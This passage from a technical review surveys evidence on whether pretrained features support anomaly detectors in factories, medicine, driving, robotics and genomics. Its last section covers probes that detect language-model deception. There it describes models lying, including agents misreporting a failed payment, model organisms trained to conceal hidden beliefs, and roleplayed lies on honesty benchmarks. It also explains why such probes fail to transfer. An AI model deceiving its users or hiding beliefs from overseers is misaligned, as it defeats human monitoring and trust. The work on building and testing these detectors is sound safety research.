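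A network can also give two visibly different images almost the same activations. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pairs in CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. The researchers selected pairs whose activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (1 means the same direction) but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a successor to DINO. With activations scaled to length 1, the two images are less than 0.32 apart in CLIP and more than 0.89 apart in DINOv2. The researchers used 150 of these "CLIP-blind pairs" to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly.

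They sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type models on matching the images in each pair with the right descriptions. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. On orientation, the best model matched 27% of the pairs correctly. ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly. One model with an ImageNet score of 84.4% matched 34.8% of all pairs, while another with 82.0% matched 37.8%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current ones.

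A CLIP-blind pair does not prove that a feature is missing. The remaining difference in the activations may be small but consistent, and a linear probe could learn to amplify it. A nearest-neighbour detector cannot learn to do this, so it would give a part that faces the wrong way nearly the same score as a correct one. The search for these pairs relied on DINOv2 to reveal the differences, so it could not find a blind spot that both networks share.

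### Anomalies from the same dataset

Many benchmarks make anomaly detection easy by taking the normal images from one dataset and the anomalies from another. If the normal images are handwritten digits and the anomalies are colour photographs, almost any feature will separate them. Yang and colleagues, whose label blindness theorem predicts failure when the training task is independent of the property of interest, designed a harder test called adjacent OOD detection. They randomly withhold a quarter of a single dataset's classes from training and treat those classes as the anomalies. They used three random splits for each of three datasets, which cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes.

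The reported AUROCs include those for SimCLR and CLIPN. SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. CLIPN learned from captioned images and uses the names of the normal classes instead of stored examples.

| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR with nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
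| SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| CLIPN, best of three scoring rules | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

Two other methods that train without labels, one by predicting an image's rotation and the other by filling in hidden parts of the image, scored between 0.46 and 0.56 on all three datasets. SimCLR had done well in tests where the anomalies came from a different dataset, so the weakness had not shown up there.

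On cars and food, CLIPN beat the classifier trained with labels. It did not on faces, where it fell to 0.442, below chance, with one of its scoring rules. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the captions, in which the names of cars and dishes meant much the same as in the test but words for emotions did not. For example, several images captioned with the word "angry" showed no human face, including one of an angry fist.

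The near-chance results for SimCLR are weaker evidence about general-purpose features, because those networks were trained only on the benchmark's own normal images, at 64 by 64 pixels, and even the classifier trained with labels struggled. Yang and colleagues consider it likely that the networks trained without labels contained little information about the classes, but a linear classifier on the same activations would be a more direct test. When Reiss and colleagues ran that test on a network pretrained on ImageNet, nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.572 for expressions, while the linear classifier reached 0.823. A distance score can therefore be near chance even when the feature is largely intact.

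### Near-perfect scores on factory photographs

The strongest evidence for frozen features comes from MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 categories of objects and textures, such as bottles, cables and leather. The training images are all normal, and the test images include defects such as scratches and contamination. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.999 with a single model for all 15 categories, and 0.993 on VisA, a similar benchmark with 12 categories. With only eight normal images per category, the AUROC on MVTec AD was still 0.987.

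Dinomaly2 trains a decoder network to reconstruct the activations of a frozen network, rather than measuring distances from stored cases. The decoder trains only on normal images, so it should reconstruct defects badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. To keep the decoder from copying its input, Guo and colleagues randomly switch off some of the activations it receives during training.

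Much simpler methods come close. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, train no network at all. They take one normal image and 30 rotated copies, compute DINOv2 activations for every patch, and find the directions that account for 99% of the variation among them. If the columns of C are those directions, the score of a patch is

s(z) = ‖(z − μ) − CCᵀ(z − μ)‖²

which is the squared length of whatever part of z lies outside them. The average AUROC was 0.971 on MVTec AD and 0.932 on VisA. Ribeiro, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *Flownomaly*, reached 0.978 and 0.953 from one image by training a small network to move noisy activations back towards normal ones. They also list a nearest-neighbour method with DINOv2 activations at 0.966 on MVTec AD, against 0.834 for PatchCore with its older network. Both methods compare patches with stored normal patches, so better features probably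 explain much of the improvement.

These results are compatible with the toy model because Lendering and colleagues use the normal images to learn which variation to ignore. Their score depends only on directions that hold the last 1% of normal variation, so changes along the main directions do not mask a defect. This works well if the normal images show the harmless variation and defects lie along other directions. Photographs of one type of part from a fixed camera come close to meeting these conditions, but photographs of many different people do not, and conversations with a chatbot presumably vary even more. If normal cases already vary along the direction of a hazard, the method discards the signal needed to detect it.

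The rotated copies also add some human judgement, because researchers include them on the assumption that orientation does not matter. Both teams left them out for MVTec AD's transistors, where it does. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the rotated copies for every category, the average AUROC fell by 0.040 on MVTec AD and 0.020 on VisA. A developer who cannot anticipate the hazard may not know which kinds of altered copies are safe to include.

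Detection performance also depends on which layer the features come from. Lendering and colleagues, using four normal images per category, measured an AUROC of 0.941 on VisA when they averaged seven middle layers of DINOv2 and 0.893 when they used only the last layer. Ribeiro and colleagues found that early layers performed much worse than middle and later ones.

### Do better general features make better detectors?

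Guo and colleagues found that networks with higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet also detected anomalies better on MVTec AD. They report that a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in detection scores (R² = 0.91). If the relationship held generally, a developer could choose a network by its ImageNet score, and blind spots would shrink as general-purpose models improved.

The evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The results include both an ImageNet accuracy and a Dinomaly2 score for only four networks. The R² between the two measures is 0.91 for those four, but two of them are variants of DINOv2, and all four have AUROCs between 0.994 and 0.998. For the eight networks tested at a lower resolution with an earlier version of Dinomaly, the R² is only about 0.54. Among those eight, the network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy was also the worst detector, so ImageNet accuracy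 may still help a developer rule out weak networks.

Larger or newer pretrained models do not always make better anomaly detectors. Ribeiro and colleagues raised the AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.947 to 0.978 by moving from the smallest DINOv2 model to the largest, but the much larger DINOv3 model, with 7 billion parameters, brought no further improvement. Lendering and colleagues found DINOv3 slightly worse than DINOv2 for their method. Guo and colleagues also reported lower scores outside factory settings, between 0.83 and 0.87 on medical scans, microscope images, outdoor equipment and drone footage.

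Detection is also harder when one detector has to handle many kinds of normal case. Researchers usually compute an AUROC for each category of MVTec AD and average the results, which in effect allows a different threshold for bottles and for cables. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the categories and ranked the images together, the AUROC of one version of Dinomaly2 fell from 0.998 to 0.989. PatchCore scored 0.890 in the pooled test. A normal cable can be further from its nearest neighbours than a defective bottle is from its own, so a single threshold either raises many false alarms on cables or misses defects in bottles. A monitor that applies one threshold to conversations about every subject could have the same problem.

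### Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* distinguishes structural defects, such as cracks and pits, from logical defects, such as missing components and incorrect assembly. A structural defect usually makes at least one image patch abnormal, but a logical defect may consist entirely of normal patches. Ribeiro and colleagues show an example from MVTec AD of a cable with two swapped wires. Their map of anomaly scores across the image was essentially empty because each piece of wire looked normal on its own. The map for a circuit board with a missing component was also empty because the gap exposed background also seen on normal boards.

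DINOv2's activations probably record the colour of each wire, but the detector scores each patch separately and does not check whether each colour is in the right place. The empty maps therefore do not show that DINOv2 lacks the necessary features. A detector that compared each position with the same position on a normal cable might catch the swap, though it could also raise false alarms when a cable lay at a slightly different angle. As with the two valves in the earlier example, the danger comes from a combination, which cannot be detected by scoring the parts separately.

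An average over all of MVTec AD can hide this weakness, because most of its defects are structural. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* tested eight older detectors on LOCO, a laboratory dataset that includes logical defects, and the best AUROC was 0.843. When each detector's threshold was set so that it missed only 2% of defective parts, the best result on LOCO was clearing 30% of the good parts. On VAD, a set of production images with more than 20 types of defect, some of them logical, PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.880 but cleared only 16.5% of the good parts at the same miss rate, so inspectors would still have had to check the other 83.5% by hand.

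## Field tests in medicine, inspection, driving, robotics and genomics

Factory photographs suit general-purpose features because they are ordinary colour pictures taken under controlled conditions. Medical scans, forest trails and DNA sequences are harder. Comparisons in these fields can also help show whether a failure comes from the features or the detector. If other features do much better with the same labels and the same kind of detector, the original features were the problem. Few researchers set out to make this comparison, but several of their results allow it.

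### Images from unfamiliar sensors

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether DINOv3, a model trained on 1.7 billion natural images, could interpret medical images without retraining. They froze three smaller versions of the model and trained only lightweight added components for each task.

On chest X-rays, a linear probe on DINOv3 features reached an average AUROC of 0.787 across 14 findings, compared with 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images from medical research articles. BiomedCLIP was slightly better at detecting pneumonia, at 0.883 against 0.871. For CT scans, a probe trained on DINOv3 features averaged over each scan's slices reached an AUROC of 0.798 across 18 abnormalities, compared with 0.731 for CT-CLIP, a specialised model trained on only about 50,000 examples. These results suggest that natural-image features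 contain a good deal of information about common chest findings. The CT probe would still be unreliable for flagging abnormalities, because on average it found 69% of them and only 39% of its flags were correct.

DINOv3 did much worse on PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer and so reflect metabolism more than anatomy. The models had to outline tumours and were graded by Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 100. On whole-body scans, the best DINOv3 model scored 14.5 and the best specialised network 62.5. The largest DINOv3 model marked 71% of the tumour tissue, as much as that specialised network did, but only 7.5% of what it marked was tumour. On tracing neurons in electron microscope images, DINOv3's errors were three to five times those of the best specialised methods.

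Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned the shapes of everyday objects, which help with anatomy but not with metabolism or very fine texture. Part of the gap arises because the specialised networks trained all their weights on the task, while DINOv3 stayed frozen and processed each slice separately. This set-up also reduced accuracy on liver CT scans, where DINOv3 scored 84 and the best specialised network scored 96. The PET result is so much worse that the features are probably missing or entangled, but a fairer test would fine-tune DINOv3 as well.

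Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, ran that test on factory and aerial images. They compared two copies of the same small network, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs from labels and the other trained to imitate a large DINOv3 model. The measure differs between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Images | ImageNet, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
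|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft seen from above | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

On colour images, the frozen DINOv3 and ImageNet networks performed fairly similarly, and DINOv3 was the better starting point for fine-tuning. On X-rays of castings, frozen DINOv3 features did far worse than frozen ImageNet features. The labels cannot explain this gap, because both networks used the same ones. Unfamiliarity with X-rays cannot fully explain it either, because ImageNet also consists of ordinary photographs. The task each network learned during pretraining must also have mattered.

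Fine-tuning on only 706 X-ray images closed most of the gap, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument that fine-tuning on limited data can hardly recover lost features. The remaining 1.9-point difference could be chance, since Gharbage and colleagues trained each network from a single random starting point.

Frozen DINOv3 features worked well on chest X-rays but badly on X-rays of castings, so the type of sensor does not by itself predict failure. The size of the relevant detail may matter more, since the chest probe had to classify a whole image while the castings detector had to locate small defects.

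### Fine detail in tissue and retinas

DINOv3 did poorly on microscope slides of tissue, even though they are colour images. Liu and colleagues used 399 slides of lymph nodes, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. They cut each slide into small patches, computed frozen features for every patch and trained a nonlinear detector that learned which patches to weight most heavily. They used the same detector and 270 training slides for every set of features.

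| Source of features | Pretraining images | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Tissue slides | 0.965 | 94% |
| CONCH | Tissue slides | 0.961 | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.842 | 78% |
| DINOv3, small | Web photographs | 0.840 | 68% |
| DINOv3, base | Web photographs | 0.805 | 63% |

This is the clearest medical evidence of a blind spot in general-purpose features. The detector missed 6% of the cancerous slides with UNI's features and about a third with DINOv3's. DINOv3 may still encode some of the relevant information, because the researchers averaged its features over each patch, which could have blurred individual cells. But a developer with 270 labelled slides could not have recovered that information with this detector. UNI and CONCH also kept an AUROC of 0.932 on slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Breast cancer is common, so these results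 do not show whether specialised pretraining helps as much with rare cancers.

The contrast that Reiss and colleagues found between nearest neighbours and linear classifiers seems to hold for chest X-rays too. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two public models shared on average fewer than one of a chest X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. Their agreement depended more on the X-ray's source dataset and angle of view than on its medical findings. None of the models matched radiologists' judgements of clinical similarity significantly better than chance. Yet when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear map from one model's features to another's, classifiers for 14 findings kept 98.7% of their AUROC after the transfer. Information about the findings was therefore readable in both models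 but had little influence on which images were close together.

Frozen features probably encode signs of retinal disease, even though anomaly detectors built on them performed poorly in one test. Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, trained a linear layer on 48,286 scans of normal retinas to reconstruct each image from frozen features. They used the largest reconstruction errors as the anomaly score, much as Dinomaly2 does. On 2,019 test scans, about half of them diseased, the AUROC was 0.440 for DINOv3, 0.577 for a network trained on ImageNet and 0.598 for RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images.

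Haghighi and colleagues suggest that large pretrained networks represent almost any visual content, so the linear layer could reconstruct diseased tissue nearly as well as normal tissue. If so, the scoring rule failed because the features represented the disease so well.

The researchers then added synthetic damage to normal scans, for example by thickening a layer of the retina, and retrained each network to place normal scans close together and damaged ones further away. Compared with retraining on reconstruction alone, this raised the AUROC from 0.510 to 0.834 for DINOv3 and from 0.625 to 0.910 for the ImageNet network. The method needed no real examples of disease, but its results depended on the type of damage. In a separate comparison, thinning the layers gave an AUROC of 0.509, imitating drusen (deposits under the retina) gave 0.796, and combining six kinds of damage gave 0.855. Drusen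 were also one of the three conditions in the test set, so the method might improve detection less for a disease that nobody thought to imitate.

Specialised pretraining helped only when normal scans were scarce. With about 240 normal scans, the full method scored 0.766 using RETFound and 0.709 using the ImageNet network. With all 48,286, it scored 0.859 using RETFound and 0.921 using the ImageNet network.

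For the retrained DINOv3, measuring distances between features instead of pixel errors raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.871. The researchers report this comparison only for retrained networks, so it does not establish how much information the frozen features contained.

### Unexpected objects on the road

Road hazards such as lost cargo or a stray animal may be missing from a car's training data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built monitors that compare each camera image with normal street scenes, mostly from German cities. They froze the image encoders of four general-purpose models and tried five scoring rules on each. The simplest rule averages a new image's similarity to every normal image. The most elaborate uses a normalising flow, a small network that learns to map normal features onto a standard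 bell-shaped distribution. It uses this mapping to compute how probable a new image's features are.

The rule mattered greatly with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. The task was to recognise street scenes into which an image generator had inserted strange objects. Average similarity achieved an AUROC of 0.60, and a normalising flow on the same frozen features achieved 0.99. At thresholds that let 95% of normal images pass, average similarity missed 83% of the altered images and the flow missed 2%. On photographs of real obstacles, the flow reduced the miss rate from 47% to 16%. Traces of the editing might explain part of the larger gain on synthetic objects, but in both tests the features contained much more information than average similarity could use.

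Pretraining also mattered. A network of the same design pretrained only on ImageNet missed 53% of the synthetic objects and 44% of the real ones, even with a normalising flow. Keser and colleagues also tried seven detectors that used features from a network trained to label street scenes. The best reached an AUROC of 0.80 on real obstacles, against 0.95 for Grounding DINO, so the general-purpose features worked better than the specialised ones here.

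The best monitor missed no images in dense artificial fog but missed 36% in light fog and 35% in real rain, where the visible change is smaller. False alarms are also a problem. If 5% of normal images trigger an alarm, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second will raise one false alarm a second.

Like other anomaly detectors, the monitor measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, and it flagged nearly every image from Indian roads. This can be useful, because a car's other systems may work badly in an unfamiliar place. A scene-labelling network's accuracy was 43.6 on all the Indian images and 49.4 on the quarter that the monitor scored as most familiar.

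*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compared simple detectors built on DINOv2. A detector that used only the network's uncertainty about each pixel had an average precision of 43% on a benchmark of road obstacles. Training with everyday objects from another dataset as stand-ins for obstacles raised this to 82%. This suggests that the detector mainly lacked labelled examples, although the extra training may also have changed the features.

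*AD4AD* shows that a detector can identify unusual images almost perfectly yet fail to locate the unusual object in them. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on 1,850 frames from a driving simulator, about 15% of which contained an unexpected object. PatchCore, the nearest-neighbour method that did well on factory photographs, had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting whether a frame contained one, but its average precision for marking the right pixels was between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the network that supplied the features. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to the way PatchCore compares patches without regard to their position.

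Dinomaly, an earlier version of the reconstruction method that led the factory benchmark, located objects much better, with an average precision of 0.66. It still tended to miss tiny or distant objects and produced misleading maps on curved roads. A distant object may occupy only a small part of one patch, so missing it resembles the failure on tissue slides. At motorway speed, a car needs to detect obstacles from far away.

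### Hazards that depend on their consequences

A log across a forest path may stop a small rover but not a tractor. Whether it is a hazard depends on its height and the robot's clearance and path, not on what kind of object it is. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAFT* that generic pretraining does not favour the features that predict such outcomes. A network may represent the log's height along with its colour, its texture and the light in the forest. A detector trained on a few accidents can rely on any of these features that separates the examples.

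To test this, they drove a wheeled rover through a forest and recorded 40 runs in which it got stuck and needed rescuing. These supplied 124 images of hazards, which they combined with 2,817 images of normal driving. In 29 of the runs the obstacle was a long, pale log, and in the other 11 it was a short, dark stump or similar piece of wood. The researchers trained each detector on one kind of hazard and tested it on the other. They scored it by

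F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. The formula gives more weight to recall because a missed hazard can damage the rover, whereas a false alarm only makes it stop.

A linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features found 5% of the hazards and scored 0.061, hardly better than the 0.042 expected from random guessing. Four methods that also adjusted a small number of weights inside the network did worse, scoring between 0.004 and 0.028. These methods had scored between 0.83 and 0.95 in cross-validation on the kind of hazard they were trained on. They had evidently learned something specific to the pale logs or the dark stumps, as a mistrained detector would.

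GAFT tells the network where to look before it sees any hazard labels. Xu and colleagues took 15,223 images with depth measurements from a different, four-legged robot. For each image they estimated the plane of the ground and gave every point a weight,

M = e^(−0.3(d − d_min))

where d is its distance from the robot in metres and d_min is the distance of the nearest point. Points less than 5 cm or more than 50 cm above the ground, or at least 5 metres away, received a weight of zero. A low branch 2 metres beyond the nearest point would get a weight of 0.55. The researchers then trained small additions to DINOv2 until its attention, which determines how much each part of the image contributes to the result, matched these weights. A penalty kept the overall representation close to the original. Finally they froze the network and trained a linear probe on the hazard images. Once in use, the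 detector needs only an ordinary camera.

The average score over ten training runs was 0.376, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 36%. Scores varied widely between runs, and the best was 0.570. Even this detector would miss many hazards, and the test covers only two shapes of obstacle in one type of terrain. But the improvement on a kind of hazard absent from its labels is large.

The experiment supports the claim about preference better than the claim that DINOv2 lacks the necessary features. Nobody trained a probe on the frozen features with plenty of examples of both hazards, so the probe may have failed because it had seen only one of them. Its threshold may also have been wrong for the new hazard, since 65% of its few alarms were correct. GAFT supplied knowledge that the labels did not contain, that low, nearby objects matter. A developer who knows what makes a hazard dangerous could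 in principle provide the same knowledge through more varied examples, but a rover would have to get stuck to produce each one.

### Crying infants and unreliable labels

People disagree about some specialised properties, which makes it hard to judge whether a model has a feature for them. Recordings of crying infants carry labels such as "hungry" or "in pain", but these are mostly caregivers' interpretations. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, checked four public collections and found 349 groups of identical recordings with different labels in different collections. In 292 of them, the labels differed on whether the infant was hungry. Some of these conflicts come from repackaging and renaming files rather than from a second person's judgement, but in either case a detector that gives each recording one label can't match both collections.

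Wu removed the duplicates, which left 1,496 clips, and tested four frozen audio models, two trained on speech and two on general sounds. Wu trained linear probes to distinguish pain from everything else in one collection, then tested them on another. On average, they scored between 19% and 35% lower than probes trained and tested on the same collection. A probe that used 252 hand-designed measurements of the sound, with no pretrained model, scored 27% lower. A blind spot created by pretraining is therefore not the most likely explanation, since differences in recording equipment, labelling and the mix of cries would affect both kinds of probe.

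Transfer helped in one direction. Probes for three of the models scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on the noisiest collection when Wu trained them on a larger one, but only about 0.45 when trained on the noisy collection itself. Wu had first removed near-copies shared by the two collections. The test clips and frozen features were the same in both cases, so the features contained usable information about pain that probes trained on the noisy collection's own labels had missed. But the test set was small, and in the full data none of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

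Brief specialised pretraining brought no clear benefit. Wu trained one of the speech models further on 4,537 unlabelled recordings of cries. A probe trained on all the available labels from the largest collection scored 0.705 with this model and 0.736 with the original. Fine-tuning the original model on the same labels raised the score to 0.822. The additional pretraining took only 96 seconds, so a longer run might do better.

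### Small supervised networks in genomics

Yang, Zhang and Bottou cite a 2025 genomics comparison as evidence that their information saturation bottleneck affects large pretrained models. The comparison, by Xu and colleagues (not the robotics researchers), used the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, a varied set of tasks on DNA sequences. Supervised networks with about 10.5 million parameters, trained from scratch on each task with the DASHA tuning procedure, averaged 0.761. The best pretrained model, Caduceus-PH, scored 0.725, and two models with 2.5 billion parameters scored 0.656 and 0.697.

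Yang, Zhang and Bottou infer that the pretrained models learned only some of the features these tasks need, and they attribute the missing ones to the sparsity bias. They add that if such models saturate regardless of size, money might be better spent on collecting data for each task.

The scores are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because they measure complete systems rather than what the features contain. The tuning procedure also contributed to the result. Two ordinary supervised networks scored 0.694 and 0.680, below several of the pretrained models. Caduceus-PH has only 1.9 million parameters, fewer than the supervised networks that beat it, so model size alone does not explain the result. The winner's average rank across the tasks was only slightly better than that of a pretrained model with 500 million parameters (3.69 against 3.81, where lower is better).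 The theory also concerns pretraining on a mixture that includes the target task, whereas most genomic models learn by predicting parts of raw DNA sequences, without the labels that define these tasks.

A more direct comparison in the same results suggests that varied pretraining data helped more on these tasks than a much larger amount of similar data. Two of the models have 500 million parameters and differ mainly in their training data. One trained on 20.5 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA) from human genomes, which are nearly identical to one another, and scored 0.625. The other trained on 174 billion base pairs from many species, less than a hundredth as much, and scored 0.700. The models with 2.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

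## Tests of deception probes on kinds of deception they were not trained on

Examples of deception by a language model are hard to collect and label. Pretraining data contain many human lies, but there are few confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone without being told to. Developers therefore train deception probes on lies they have requested or staged, and hope the probes will also catch other lies. A probe could fail to do so because the model represents other lies differently or not at all, or because the probe learned something incidental about the training examples, such as the presence of an instruction to lie.

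### Kinds of falsehood

A falsehood is **instructed** if the prompt tells the model to produce it and **spontaneous** if not, although the situation may still provide an incentive. For example, a model acting as a company's assistant might hide a data breach from a customer without being told to.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also classifies *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, by how a researcher can recognise them. A knowing falsehood is **contextual** if the conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, as when a tool reports a failed payment and the agent tells the user that the payment went through. It is **introspective** if labelling it requires further knowledge of the model. For example, the same denial of a hidden goal can be honest from one model and a lie from another. A monitor that reads only the text cannot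 tell the lie from the honest denial, so a probe could add most in these cases.

A detector of knowing falsehoods does not cover all deception. An agent may mislead its user without saying anything false, for example by listing the steps it completed and omitting the ones it abandoned.

### Why the labels are uncertain

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

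Much deceptive behaviour can be explained by a simpler process than strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as a strategy would. The two kinds of deception may have little in common inside the network, so a probe that detects all strategic deception could still miss the simpler kind entirely.

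The second problem is that the model may be roleplaying. In one test from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's lines is not trying to fool the reader, so a probe for deceptive intent might correctly not flag such a response.

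Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was the rival model Qwen, it was very hard to convince otherwise, but when it was playing a MASK character, a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations may therefore be mislabelling an honest mistake.

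Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods, so they must prove what the model believes, but not that it intends to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that showing a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that they can detect in some other way. Wrong labels can also lower the score of a sound probe or raise the score of one that detects fiction.

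### Transfer from instructed lies

The most common method for training a deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They wrote simple statements of fact as the model's own responses, once under a system prompt that asks it to be honest and once under a prompt that asks it to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. The probe's input leaves out the end of each statement, so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate on more realistic deception. Recall fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.

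Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how well this recipe works on ten deception datasets, using the language model Gemma 2 9B. The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. On one part of MASK it scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The researchers then had Claude write 57 more pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, some aimed at particular types of deception, such as bluffing, exaggeration or concealment, and trained a separate probe on each pair.

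The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The second figure is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its test score, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could still get much of this improvement. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In a repeat on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

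When Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the features were good enough for a linear probe to detect deception. These oracle probes may owe part of their success to accidental clues within each dataset. But the gap between 0.993 and 0.797 is large, and it means that even a well-matched prompt captured only part of the difference that a linear probe could detect.

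A second comparison shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of conversations in which an assistant makes up, exaggerates or leaves out facts. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark. Some probes read the model's answer. Others read its activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", to which the researchers had supplied the answer "No". The table gives AUROCs for probes about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

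| Kind of lie | Answer, trained on DolusChat | Follow-up, trained on DolusChat | Follow-up, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last two columns use the same activations and the same form of linear probe, so only the training examples can explain the gap between them. On denials of hazardous knowledge, an AUROC of 0.12 is as informative as one of 0.88, because the probe separated lies from honest answers but usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie inversely to a plain fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned some feature of the DolusChat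 lies that denials of knowledge lack, perhaps a confident and helpful tone. In either case the detector was mistrained, and more flexible probes did not fix this. A probe that could also use products of pairs of activations averaged 0.42 after transfer, against 0.47 for the plain linear one.

Wrong answers to hazardous questions stand out because even the probes trained on them did only moderately well. On a second model, Gemma 2 27B, such a probe reached just 0.61. This could mean the model has no clear feature for this kind of lie, but the labels are also in doubt. In an early version of the test, since revised, the user announces a plan to build a biological weapon and demands a single letter as the answer. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which is closer to an awkward refusal than to a lie. Cooney and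 colleagues also found errors in this benchmark's labels.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Some researchers create *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that it can be studied. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so many existing organisms may not be lying in any useful sense. The researchers therefore trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One believes that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. When asked to translate into French a sentence that did not reveal the speaker's gender, the gender organism used feminine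 word endings.

Researchers tested the instruction-pair probe and a new one, Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to whether it lied. On instructed lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that pass) was 0.85 for the instruction-pair probe and 0.81 for Did-You-Lie. On the model organisms, it was 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

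The AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the instruction-pair probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Cooney and colleagues had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and at that threshold the instruction-pair probe was almost useless on the organisms. It therefore failed partly because the threshold was poorly placed for the organisms and partly because the probe had become less reliable at ranking deceptive answers above honest ones.

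Another test separated the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of how the model had learned it. The researchers gave the original Qwen models a prompt describing the gender secret instead of fine-tuning them. The instruction-pair probe did badly here too, so the kind of lie explains its poor performance. Did-You-Lie kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the organism.

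### Spontaneous lies

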